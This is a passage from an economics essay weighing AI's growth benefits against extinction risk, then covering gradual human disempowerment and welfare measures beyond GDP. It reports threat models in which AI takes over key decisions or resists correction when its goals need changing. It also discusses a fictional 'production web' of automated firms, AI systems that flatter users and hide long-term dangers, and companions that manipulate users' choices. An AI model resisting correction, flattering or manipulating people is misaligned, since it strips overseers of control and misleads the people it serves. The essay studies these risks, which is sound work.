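| 20% | 34.9% | 0.25% | 0.0011% |
| 30% | 45.4% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 40% | 52.9% | 0.30% | 0.0012% |

(One sentence in the paper gives the figure for 30 percent growth at γ = 1.5 as 0.0028 percent, which is a misprint for 0.28.)

In the middle column, making growth eight times as fast raises the tolerable risk from about 0.1 to 0.3 percent. That supports Jones's conclusion that faster growth does little to raise the tolerable risk of extinction, but the risk levels themselves are hard to believe. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, life would stop being worth living at less than a dollar a year.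 A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with 6 years' consumption for Jones.

Using Jones's value in the same calculation at γ = 1.5 gives tolerable risks of about 7 percent for 5 percent growth and 17 percent for 40 percent growth. The choice of value for life changes the tolerable risk about sixtyfold, while the whole range of growth rates changes it less than threefold. Jones's value is also awkward, because at γ = 1.5 it implies that living on less than about $2,500 a year is worse than death, though many people live on less than that and want to go on living. The true value is probably between the two values, and so the tolerable risks are probably between the two sets of results.

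### Extinction that comes later

Jones's second model resolves the danger at the moment of adoption. Growiec and Prettner also consider AI that is safe at first and fails later, perhaps because its goals don't adapt as people learn more about what they want. They divide the risk into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over the main decisions (*p*₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (*p*₃), and that they are right at first but AI resists correction when they need to change (*p*₄). The chance of doom is then

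p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each probability is one half, this comes to 19 percent. If AI is certain to arrive, takes over with probability 0.8, and has a 10 percent chance of each failure, it comes to 15 percent. The totals are similar, but explosive growth is much more likely in the second case if Growiec and Prettner are right that it requires AI to take over. They think slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. On their view, a forecast of 30 percent growth is also a forecast that people will have given up control, and AI taking over raises both the benefit and the danger.

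Extinction is less bad if it comes later, though by less than one might expect. Suppose AI will certainly kill everyone, but only after a known number of years of fast growth. At γ = 1.5, with 3 percent discounting, people should accept 30 percent growth only if extinction is at least 196 years away. That minimum is 228 years with 5 percent growth and 194 with 40 percent. At γ = 1, it falls from 92 years to 37 over the same range, so a growth forecast matters much more.

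Faster growth can also increase the danger. Growiec and Prettner try a rule in which the annual chance of extinction rises with the logarithm of consumption, because a bigger AI-run economy causes more pollution, builds more dangerous technology or changes society in ways that people can't withstand. In a simple version of this rule, humanity's expected remaining lifespan is inversely proportional to the square root of the growth rate, so quadrupling the growth rate halves that lifespan. At γ = 1.5, they find essentially no level of this risk worth accepting, at any growth rate they try. When they cap the annual risk, the cap has to be below about 1 in 11,000 for 30 percent growth to be worthwhile. Both results use their very high value of life and assume that nobody acts to reduce the danger as it grows.

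### The case that faster growth is safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) drops that last assumption and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Halting progress would still be dangerous, because the world already has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer diseases. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the annual risk eventually falls towards zero, since a risk that stays above some fixed positive level makes catastrophe certain in the end. Faster progress could make that fall happen sooner.

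Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, and the world has to pass through a dangerous stage with a risk of 0.1 percent a year. The chance of catastrophe during that stage is 9.5 percent if it lasts a century and 4.9 percent if it lasts 50 years. Faster technological progress may make the risk rise sooner, but it lowers the total risk because the world spends fewer years in danger.

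Wealth may help as well. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model, the annual risk rises with technology but falls when society gives up some of the consumption that technology makes possible. As a society gets richer, extra consumption matters less and the future is worth more, so it gives up more consumption for safety. The risk can then rise and later fall, a pattern called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. Expecting a richer future also gives people a reason to be more careful now. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes this as a "pivot to safety" and finds the general idea consistent with data.

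In this model, long-run survival requires the share of potential consumption that people give up to approach 100 percent. Actual consumption can still rise, because potential consumption grows faster than the remaining share shrinks, but GDP would be a poor guide to how much people consumed.

The argument applies to a balanced speed-up of all technology, and AI could easily speed up some kinds more than others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which danger grows with technology while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. The annual risk is

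(1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2)

where *t* is time and *k* sets how fast the dangerous technology advances. If *k* is 0.5, the chance of surviving forever is about 14 percent. If *k* is 1.5, it is zero. Making AI more capable without making alignment research or defences against engineered diseases go faster looks a lot like raising *k*.

Developing a technology can also be dangerous, apart from the danger of having it. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never doing the most advanced ones would lower it. In a newer version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that faster growth raises this kind of risk if doing many experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous. A race to build superintelligence might well meet that condition, because each company has less time to learn from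 its last system before training the next.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in the newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, people don't have to choose between consumption and safety. This is a good argument against treating stagnation as safe. But it also implies that growth can be too fast, and it doesn't establish whether 15 or 30 percent a year is above or below the safest rate.

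*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that superintelligent AI could reduce dangers other than AI, such as engineered pandemics, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. Delay therefore tends to lower the total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the rest. Growiec and Prettner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a one-in-six chance of extinction by 2100, with about 10 percentage points from AI and about 7 from everything else. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the total at about 5 percent, with 3 points from AI. Both estimates favour delay, provided people use the time to make AI safer.

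### Made-up probabilities

Growiec and Prettner collect estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that range from under 0.01 percent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to over 95 percent, from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Superforecasters have put it at 0.38 percent, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at about 50 percent. Critics can fairly call all these estimates guesses, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability.

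Calculating a cutoff avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require an estimate of the risk. People can then argue about whether the true risk is above or below the cutoff. Two people could agree on every growth forecast and still disagree about what to do. With γ = 2, someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure should go ahead even if AI raises growth only from 2 to 3 percent, while someone who accepts Hinton's estimate should refuse even if AI would bring infinite consumption and a 200-year life.

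Uncertainty about the risk also doesn't justify ignoring it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) ran 10 million simulations with different values for the danger, the effectiveness of safety spending and the value of life. The risk without such spending ranged evenly from 0 to 2 percent, and the simulations gave no weight to future generations. The best level of spending averaged 8 percent of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it. When the risk ranged up to 10 percent, the average rose to 21 percent of GDP and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13 percent.

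Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a 0.3 percent risk of death from Covid. In a survey of experts, the median estimate of the risk from AI was 5 percent. Jones thinks it is easy to justify spending at least $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, on reducing that risk.

Growth makes spending to reduce extinction risk easier to afford. At γ = 1, with 30 percent annual growth, Growiec and Prettner calculate that people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing that fast would make up an eightfold drop in consumption in about seven years.

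### How much the future counts

The discount rate matters because extinction destroys a very long future, and a high rate makes most of that future worthless. But lowering the rate can move the cutoff in either direction. With γ = 2 and no medical benefits, reducing Jones's overall discount rate from 2 percent to 0.55 percent lowers the cutoff for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. At a rate of zero, no risk would be acceptable, because ordinary growth would eventually make people almost as well off and everyone's descendants would be at stake.

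If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent, because longer lives benefit every future generation and those generations now count almost as much as the present one. The 91 percent figure depends heavily on population growth in the model. Jones gives a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting of the future. Doubling the length of life then doubles total welfare, which would justify a risk of up to 50 percent.

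Growiec and Prettner also find that the effect of a lower discount rate depends on γ. At γ = 1 and 30 percent growth, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 0.2 percent raises the tolerable risk from 34 to 88 percent, because people put more weight on the enormous consumption to come. At γ = 1.5, the same change lowers the tolerable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 percent. Anyone who defends growth by appealing to the long-term future therefore needs to say how much the extra consumption would be worth to the people who get it.

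### Waiting to learn more

Society can choose to build AI later, as well as now or never. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that might prove harmful and whose harms society can learn about over time. They find that the best policy is to adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more productive technology would do more damage if it went wrong, so society has more reason to learn about the risk before the whole economy relies on it.

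Jones's second model can give a rough estimate of how much people lose by waiting. With γ = 2, 10 percent growth and a 4 percent risk of extinction, the gamble is worth taking because the risk is below the cutoff. Waiting ten years would still be better if it reduced the risk to 2.9 percent, because people who already have most of the utility that consumption can provide lose little by getting rich a decade later.

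People lose much more from a delay if they are waiting for cures. If AI also halves mortality, a ten-year delay that eliminates the extinction risk is worthwhile only if that risk is above about 5.8 percent. At 10 percent, the bottom of Hubinger's range, the delay would have to cut the risk roughly in half to be worthwhile. In the later work, Jones raises the possible compromise of concentrating on narrow AI for purposes such as medical research.

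Gans (2024) considers the best rate of AI adoption when the harms are uncertain. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarizes the case for a pause as a case for learning during it. If people can learn about the harms only by using the technology, they may as well use it, unless they are very worried. This is persuasive for harms such as misinformation, where society can observe the effects and correct its mistakes. But nobody can learn from extinction afterwards, so the evidence has to come from tests, smaller accidents and research on systems that aren't yet powerful enough to be deadly.

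All these calculations also assume that someone can decide for everyone. A company that waits while its rivals continue gives up profits and may barely reduce the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman find that firms left to themselves adopt a risky technology inefficiently, because others bear some of the harm.

### Fat tails

Average outcomes can mislead when the worst ones are bad enough. The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about climate change in 2009. A probability distribution has a "fat tail" if the probability of outcomes falls only slowly as they get more extreme. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss has no limit, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer gives a usable answer. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

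It doesn't carry over directly to Jones's models, where the worst outcome is extinction, which counts as zero. The most people can lose is the whole value of the future, which is finite. But the distribution of someone's beliefs about the risk still matters. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 90 percent chance that AI's extinction risk is only 0.1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 50 percent. The average is 5.1 percent, just above the γ = 2 cutoff for 10 percent growth. The economist should therefore turn the gamble down, despite thinking AI is probably very safe, unless it also brings medical benefits.

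The distribution of possible gains can also have a fat tail, and if γ is below 1, a small chance of extraordinary growth can outweigh everything else in the calculation. In Growiec and Prettner's results for γ = 0.7, with a 1 percent discount rate, growth of only 5 percent a year is enough to justify any risk short of certain extinction. People who reject that conclusion have a reason to think utility has a ceiling. If it does, even the highest growth forecast can add only a limited amount to the case for AI.

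Weitzman's problem returns if some futures are worse than extinction. With γ = 2, Jones's utility function turns negative when consumption falls below a seventh of today's American average, or about $5,700 a year, and it then falls without limit. That threshold is far too high, since it implies that most people in sub-Saharan Africa would be better off dead. The formula is least reliable for very bad lives, the lives a fat-tail argument depends on. It also measures survivors' welfare only by consumption, so it would rate a future highly if people were rich, even if they had lost control of what happened to them.

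## Checking whether people still direct the economy

Even if growth matches the highest forecasts, households share in it, and no catastrophe kills anyone, people might still end up with little say over what the economy produces or how their governments treat them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI system rebelling. In its scenario, companies, governments and individuals hand work and decisions to AI because each benefits from doing so, and institutions that used to need people gradually stop needing them.

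Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture. It can be *relative* or *absolute*, and output can grow quickly in either case. In the relative form, which is milder, people stay comfortable or even get richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the absolute form, they struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy, perhaps because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

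### What institutions have needed people for

People influence the economy on purpose when they strike, boycott a company or give to charity, but Kulveit and colleagues think they have had more influence by being useful. A café serves good coffee to people who can pay for it, and they can pay because some employer needs their work. Nobody along the supply chain has to care about them. People have been the main suppliers of labor and also the main buyers, with consumer spending making up about 70 percent of US GDP.

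If AI does the work more cheaply, most people lose income, which is why the labour share falls in the economists' scenarios. With less to spend, they have less influence as customers. Employers who can manage without strikers no longer have to worry about strikes, and an industry that people refuse to join on moral grounds can use AI instead.

Governments have needed people's taxes, labour and military service. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research suggesting that this need led states to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to shoot their neighbours. AI companies could supply the tax revenue instead, and surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could do much of the policing without relying on people who might refuse orders.

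Votes are harder to replace, but elections can continue while having less influence on what governments do. Ministers may rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain existing ones. Officials who no longer need the public's cooperation can also ignore protests more safely.

Culture, including beliefs and customs as well as art and media, has needed people to remember it and pass it on. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which put some limit on how harmful a successful idea could be. AI can now write and recommend material itself. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Some of those models now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little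 harm, but it spread partly because models reproduce it easily.

Most of this is reasoning from history, and nobody has measured to what extent institutions treat people well because they need them. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work, but pensioners vote and live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No modern state has had a population that it didn't need for anything, so we can't tell from the evidence what such a state would do.

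One institution may not correct the failures of another. If people lose their wages, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this solves the economic problem by making people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Companies can also influence the institutions that are supposed to correct them, as tobacco companies did for decades by using their profits to sway lawmakers and public opinion.

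### The pressure to hand over decisions

A company that would prefer to keep people in charge may have to hand decisions to AI, because it would lose business waiting for a committee while its rivals let AI choose suppliers and approve investments within seconds. Growiec and Prettner expect this kind of competition to push people out of decisions across the whole economy. They expect the change to be permanent, because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's.

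Rules and expectations also push employers to replace people with AI. Employers have to pay payroll taxes and follow labour laws when they hire people, but have few such obligations when they use AI. Young people have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon replace, and once fewer people have the skill, employers have fewer alternatives to AI.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale AI risks, includes a story about where this could lead. Technology companies sell management software that turns out to do most of a manager's job. Fully automated companies make deals faster and prefer to trade with others that are equally fast, while companies that insist on human workers go out of business. Output soars, goods get cheaper, and the average quality of life improves in almost every country. Eventually, automated companies in materials, property,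 construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can supply one another with everything they need. Critch and Russell call this closed loop a *production web*.

The companies in the story pursue a mixture of profit, size and status that their software learned by imitating human executives. Their boards can't tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that they don't, people rely on the companies for basic needs, and the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. In the best case, people shut the companies down and face decades of hardship.

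The story is fiction and doesn't show how likely such an outcome is. It requires that companies can do without people at every step, and that governments fail to act while acting is still easy. Critch and Russell point out that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to regulate. They also cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies briefly wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market. The crash supports their argument because nobody planned it, but people reversed it afterwards, which gives some reason for optimism.

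### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares governments that would depend on AI profits with governments that depend on oil. Countries rich in natural resources often grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a ruler with oil money gains little from educating people or keeping them healthy. Drago and Laine expect AI to give governments and companies even less reason to invest in people, because AI could also replace the workers and guards that an oil state still needs, and because it won't run out.

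The evidence offered for the theory is mixed. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of minerals, but about 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This example is weak evidence because the minerals are still in the ground and the country has been through long wars.

Equatorial Guinea and Oman make a better comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, under autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil share the revenue when they fear a revolt.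 AI surveillance and weapons could remove that fear.

Norway is the best counterexample. It has saved over $300,000 per person in an oil fund and is among the happiest countries in the world. Its government gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, and the Congolese government gets about a third from mining, yet people in the two countries live very different lives. Drago and Laine explain that Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not.

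That is encouraging for the democracies where much AI is developed. But if oil provides 30 percent of Norway's revenue, the other 70 percent comes from elsewhere, so its government has always needed a working population. The comparison with oil may also exaggerate AI companies' power. Oil left in the ground keeps much of its value, but an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of its rivals, and competition could pass much of the gain on to customers.

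### How output can triple while people consume no more

GDP doesn't show whether people are losing influence over the economy, because a million dollars that an automated company spends on a data centre counts the same as a million dollars that households spend on dinners.

Suppose an economy with no government or foreign trade has an annual GDP of 100, of which people consume 80 and companies invest 20. Years later, GDP has tripled to 300, but people still consume 80, and companies invest the other 220 in chips, power stations and robots.

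This might be ordinary saving. Say the economy now has 600 of capital, each unit of capital produces 0.5 a year without workers, and a tenth of it wears out each year. Replacing what wears out takes 60, so if the owners stopped expanding, they could consume 240 a year from then on:

| | At the start | Later | Later, if the owners stop expanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Consumption | 80 | 80 | 240 |
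| Investment | 20 | 220 | 60 |

If they kept consumption at 80 for another five years before stopping, they could then consume about 940 a year. Someone who owns a fair share of the capital and expects to live that long might be happy to wait.

The growth rate doesn't show when the waiting will end. In this economy, it is 0.5 times the share of output that companies invest, minus 0.1 for wear. Growth is 40 percent a year when people consume nothing, 27 percent when they consume 80, and zero when they consume 240. So if two forecasts assume the same technology, people may consume less in the one with faster growth. Models of full automation tend to work like this. In the model in Restrepo (2025), long-run growth comes from adding computing power, and the labour share eventually falls to zero.

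Whether the 220 is harmless saving depends on who holds the claims to it, such as shares, pension rights or the power to tax. If most households hold these claims and can sell them or enforce them in court, then they have put off consumption by choice. If a few people hold the claims, everyone else has missed out on that consumption. And if competition forces every company to reinvest all it earns, or the government can seize shares at will, even the owners may never be able to spend their wealth. Some of the capital may also be useless to them, since they can't quickly turn a warehouse of specialized chips into a hospital.

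Looking at consumption instead of GDP catches most of this, but maybe not all of it. Kulveit (2026) argues in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that if AI systems come to own capital and spend money on their own goals, economists should probably count that spending as consumption too. Total consumption could then rise without people getting any of the increase.

### Whether ownership would protect people

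Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is the most detailed critique of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Davidson argues that if people no longer earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and could have AI systems invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, he argues, they would have little chance to get rich, because people could make more copies until each copy's pay barely covered the computing power it runs on, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson concludes that economic power would probably become concentrated among a few people, but that humanity as a whole wouldn't lose it.

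Millidge (2025) doubts that capital owners would keep their position, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, European aristocrats owned most of the capital, as land, and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years, they had lost their dominance, in many countries without violence. Factories and railways earned more than farmland, and most of the growth came from new companies that the landowners hadn't invested in. Investors today can't easily buy a share of everything either, because index funds mostly track companies that are already large.

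Readers of Millidge's essay objected that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that the surviving families are a tiny remnant of the old landowning class. If the objection is right, the example fits relative disempowerment, in which owners lose power but stay comfortable. Another reader pointed out that well-aligned AI would change the comparison, because it would be as if the new industrialists had all worked to enrich the aristocrats.

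Kulveit, replying to Davidson, also argued that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it, so people who live on investments depend more on the state's goodwill than workers do. Davidson answered that everyone already depends on the state to protect property. Someone replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses all their savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Without wages, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position.

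Kulveit also noted that Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, though the King has no say in how the government spends it. Formal ownership might similarly stop giving owners any control. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, so the example does little to show that owners would lose control without noticing.

Davidson suggests that governments could give everyone capital to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that people's incomes wouldn't depend on a new political decision every year. This would help people who own nothing now, but it would still rely on governments keeping their promises to people whose work they don't need.

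### Whether companies need customers

Companies need buyers, but the buyers don't have to be households, contrary to the common objection that companies can't sell their products if nobody has any money. In the example, other companies buy 220 of the 300 that the economy produces. Drago and Laine expect companies, governments and the very rich to trade with one another to pursue their own goals, such as military security or a colony on Mars. The café chain would then close, while the energy company would do better than ever.

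Davidson replies that if people control all the spare income, companies will build chips only to the extent that this eventually helps make something people want. That is reasonable, but the argument then depends on how many people hold the income.

The objection is stronger for the transition. If households lose their wages before other buyers take their place, companies lose sales and growth slows. Moll and Imas therefore list finding buyers for the extra output as one of the conditions for double-digit growth. A forecast of 15 percent growth assumes that somebody will buy the output, but it doesn't imply that the buyers will be ordinary people.

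### Whether people could change course

Nobody has to let AI run a company, and a board that regrets doing so can hire human managers again. Davidson argues that gradual change also gives people time to understand the problem, and that AI could help them solve it. Only a few governments and companies lead in AI, so their leaders should be able to reach an agreement, especially if they can see that they are about to lose power.

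One *Gradual Disempowerment* author replied that leaders might choose to lose control. Someone could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. As more people made such deals, others would have to follow to stay competitive. Even leaders who all want an agreement can fail to reach one, because there is no obviously fair way to divide the benefits.

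Automation also gets harder to reverse over time. A company that automates its accounts this year can rehire its accountants next year, but it can't do so after a generation in which nobody trained as an accountant. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees to survive.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes a different objection, that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out people's resistance. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of influence leads to further losses, and little counteracts them. But history is full of strikes, political movements and sudden reversals, and people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI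 could similarly cause major social conflict before anyone builds it.

Jedlička's argument is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power without resisting. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. People are also more likely to resist when they can see what they are losing, and rising incomes could make that harder to see. If Jedlička is right, a growth forecast that assumes everyone will quietly accept automation may also be too high.

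### Whether aligned AI would help

People can hand decisions to AI without losing control over them. Davidson points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an AI that represented someone's interests could give that person more control over events. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* compares an AI that its user can still correct to artificial legs, rather than to a sedan chair carried by other people. Davidson guesses that *all* people losing power despite AI being aligned is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

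Kulveit replied that it matters whom the AI is aligned with. A government's AI that serves the state as an institution could leave every official, including the president, approving decisions they don't really make. If it serves the president personally, the country is on the way to dictatorship. AI could be perfectly obedient in both cases without helping ordinary citizens.

Companies may also not use the safest AI they know how to build. If a carefully aligned system is slower or more expensive than one aligned less carefully, competition will favour the less careful one. Davidson came to find a version of this fairly convincing. In it, AI systems flatter their users and play down long-term dangers because users like that, not because the systems seek power. Fewer and fewer people want to hear the truth, companies stop offering it, and most of the world's resources go to purposes nobody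 would have chosen. Davidson still considers this unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to everything else.

Serving people's wishes is harder still if AI can change them. Kulveit compares future adults to a five-year-old whose parents can alter what the child wants just by explaining the consequences or suggesting something new. Laws already protect children from some kinds of influence, and adults might come to need similar protection. Davidson replies that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But owners of social media accounts already publish clickbait because it makes money, so human ownership alone wouldn't stop AI from manipulating its audience.

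Davidson and Kulveit disagree mainly about whether a small elite would keep control or lose it too. For most people, the answer would make less difference than it first appears, because they would lose their influence either way. One can therefore worry about whether AI growth will benefit the public without first settling that dispute.

### Three different losses

Discussions of disempowerment often don't distinguish between political influence, control over AI systems and people's control over their own lives. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes "disenfranchisement", in which humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops, from "incapacitation", in which people lose the ability to build a good life. Bales argues that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and considers the case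 for expecting that speculative.

People can lose political influence while AI remains fully under human control. A few officials might command obedient AI systems, cancel elections and still pay everyone a generous income. Welfare could rise under such a government, as Oman's rulers improved health enormously without giving people much say. But nobody could stop the next ruler from cutting the payments. Losing the vote mainly makes people's welfare less secure, though many would also mind losing the vote itself.

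A country can also keep free elections and still lose control over AI. Its voters might choose the government while nobody understood the AI systems running the courts and the power grid well enough to correct or replace them. If those systems served people well, welfare might even be higher than under human management. But a mistake in their goals would become permanent, and people might not discover it for decades.

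A person can stop directing their own life even in a democracy where engineers could switch off any AI system. Suppose a company designs an AI companion to be as hard to leave as possible. The companion gradually talks a user out of seeing friends and looking for work, and steers most of the user's choices, while a state income covers the bills. By the usual economic measures, the user has more consumption and leisure than before. Someone who thinks only pleasant feelings matter might agree that the user's life has improved, but on most other views of what makes a life go well, it has got worse. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of welfare falling while consumption rises. Consumption may even rise because of the loss of control, since the user pays for the companion every month.

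## Choosing measures of welfare in place of output

Economists have long known that output is an unreliable guide to welfare. Simon Kuznets, who helped design the first national income accounts, warned in 1934 that very little can be inferred from a nation's income about how well its people live. Economists have since built several alternatives, and each depends on what its designers chose to include. Some things that could go wrong with AI aren't in any of them.

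### Consumption-equivalent welfare

Suppose you have to live a whole life as a random person in France, without knowing whether you will be rich or poor, how much you will work or when you will die. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) measures welfare by λ, the fraction of American consumption that would make you equally willing to live as a random American instead. If λ is 0.9, life in France is as good as life in the United States would be if every American consumed 10 percent less.

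In the simplest version, a year of life in a country has a utility of

u = ū + ln c + v(ℓ) − σ²/2

Here *c* is average consumption, ℓ is the share of waking time that people don't spend in paid work, and σ measures how unequal consumption is. The constant ū is the value of being alive, as in Jones's later work on extinction. If *e* is life expectancy at birth, then

ln λ = u × (e − e_US)/e_US + ln(c/c_US) + [v(ℓ) − v(ℓ_US)] − (σ² − σ_US²)/2

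The four terms compare length of life, consumption, leisure and inequality. The inequality term follows from logarithmic utility, which implies an inequality aversion of 1.

For 13 countries, Jones and Klenow had survey data on individuals, so they could also count how unevenly people share the work. In 2005, France's GDP per person was only 67 percent of America's. The last column below shows how the French figure changes with each adjustment:

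| | France | United States | Effect | France (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | | | | 67.2 |
| Share of GDP that people consume | 79.0% | 89.7% | −14% | 57.7 |
| Life expectancy | 80.1 years | 77.4 years | +17% | 67.4 |
| Hours worked per person per year | 535 | 877 | +9% | 73.2 |
| Inequality of consumption (σ) | 0.422 | 0.538 | +11% | 81.1 |
| Inequality of hours (standard deviation) | 747 | 1,091 | +13% | 91.8 |

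France's welfare is 92 percent of the American level. The French live only 3.5 percent longer than Americans, but this raises France's relative welfare by 17 percent because a year of life is worth more than four years' consumption. Working less lowers French GDP, which doesn't include the value of the free time people gain.

Across the 13 countries, welfare and GDP per person have a correlation of 0.98, close to the 0.96 that defenders of GDP often cite, but the typical gap between them is about 35 percent. In poorer countries, welfare is usually lower than income suggests. South Africa had 16 percent of American income but 7.4 percent of American welfare, mainly because people died young and consumption was extremely unequal.

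This measure would reflect several effects of AI better than GDP does. Tripling output would not raise it if people consumed no more than before, as in the economy that spends everything extra on chips and robots. If AI cured diseases and people lived longer, the measure would rise a lot.

Unemployment is harder to account for. Jones and Klenow calculate leisure by subtracting hours of work from waking hours, so an accountant who loses a job to AI and spends all day applying for others is counted as having more leisure. The adjustment for unequal hours offsets some of this gain, but being out of work against your will still counts the same as being retired. They also leave out non-fatal illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom.

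### GDP-B and consumer surplus

Consumer surplus is the most that someone would pay for a product minus what they actually pay. If you would pay up to $30 a month for a free chatbot, your surplus is $30 a month, but the chatbot adds little or nothing to the household spending counted in GDP. In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) propose a version of GDP that includes such benefits (the B stands for benefits), which they estimate with experiments.

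The best-known experiment involved 2,885 American Facebook users in 2016 and 2017. Each person chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen amount between $1 and $1,000. To encourage honest answers, the researchers carried out the choice for one in every 200 participants and checked remotely that those who took the money stayed off the site. They then fitted a demand curve to the share of people who refused each offer and estimated that half of users would have given up Facebook for $42.17 a month.

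That is about $506 a year, or $102 billion for America's 202 million users. Counting this value would have added 0.05 percentage points a year to growth between 2003 and 2017. A second method, which also values Facebook's first appearance, gives 0.11 points, but it requires an estimate of the price at which nobody would want Facebook. The estimate used was $2,152 a year. Including the highest and lowest offers, which were excluded as too noisy, would have raised it to $8,126. Experimental estimates are often this sensitive to the few people who value a product most.

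Collis and Brynjolfsson have applied the same idea to generative AI. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their estimate that Americans got $97 billion of surplus from it in 2024, compared with about $7 billion of US revenue for the main providers. Slides by Collis show the calculation, which multiplies 82.3 million users by $98 a month and by 12 months.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab repeated the exercise with larger samples. It estimated a surplus of $116 billion for July 2025, based on 98.8 million users and the same $98 a month. By March 2026 the surplus had grown to $172 billion, with 115.3 million users valuing AI at an average of $124.50 a month. The lab's latest figure, for July 2026, is $183 billion. New users account for the growth since March, as the average value per user fell slightly.

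These are large sums, but even the latest is only about half a percent of US GDP, and most of it goes to a minority of users. The typical user in July 2025 would have given up AI for a month for about $3. In the data on Collis's slides, 44 percent of users would have accepted $1, while 12 percent would have refused $400. Unlike the Facebook participants, people in the AI surveys didn't have to go through with their choices. The totals could be too low, because the lab doesn't count value above $500 a month.

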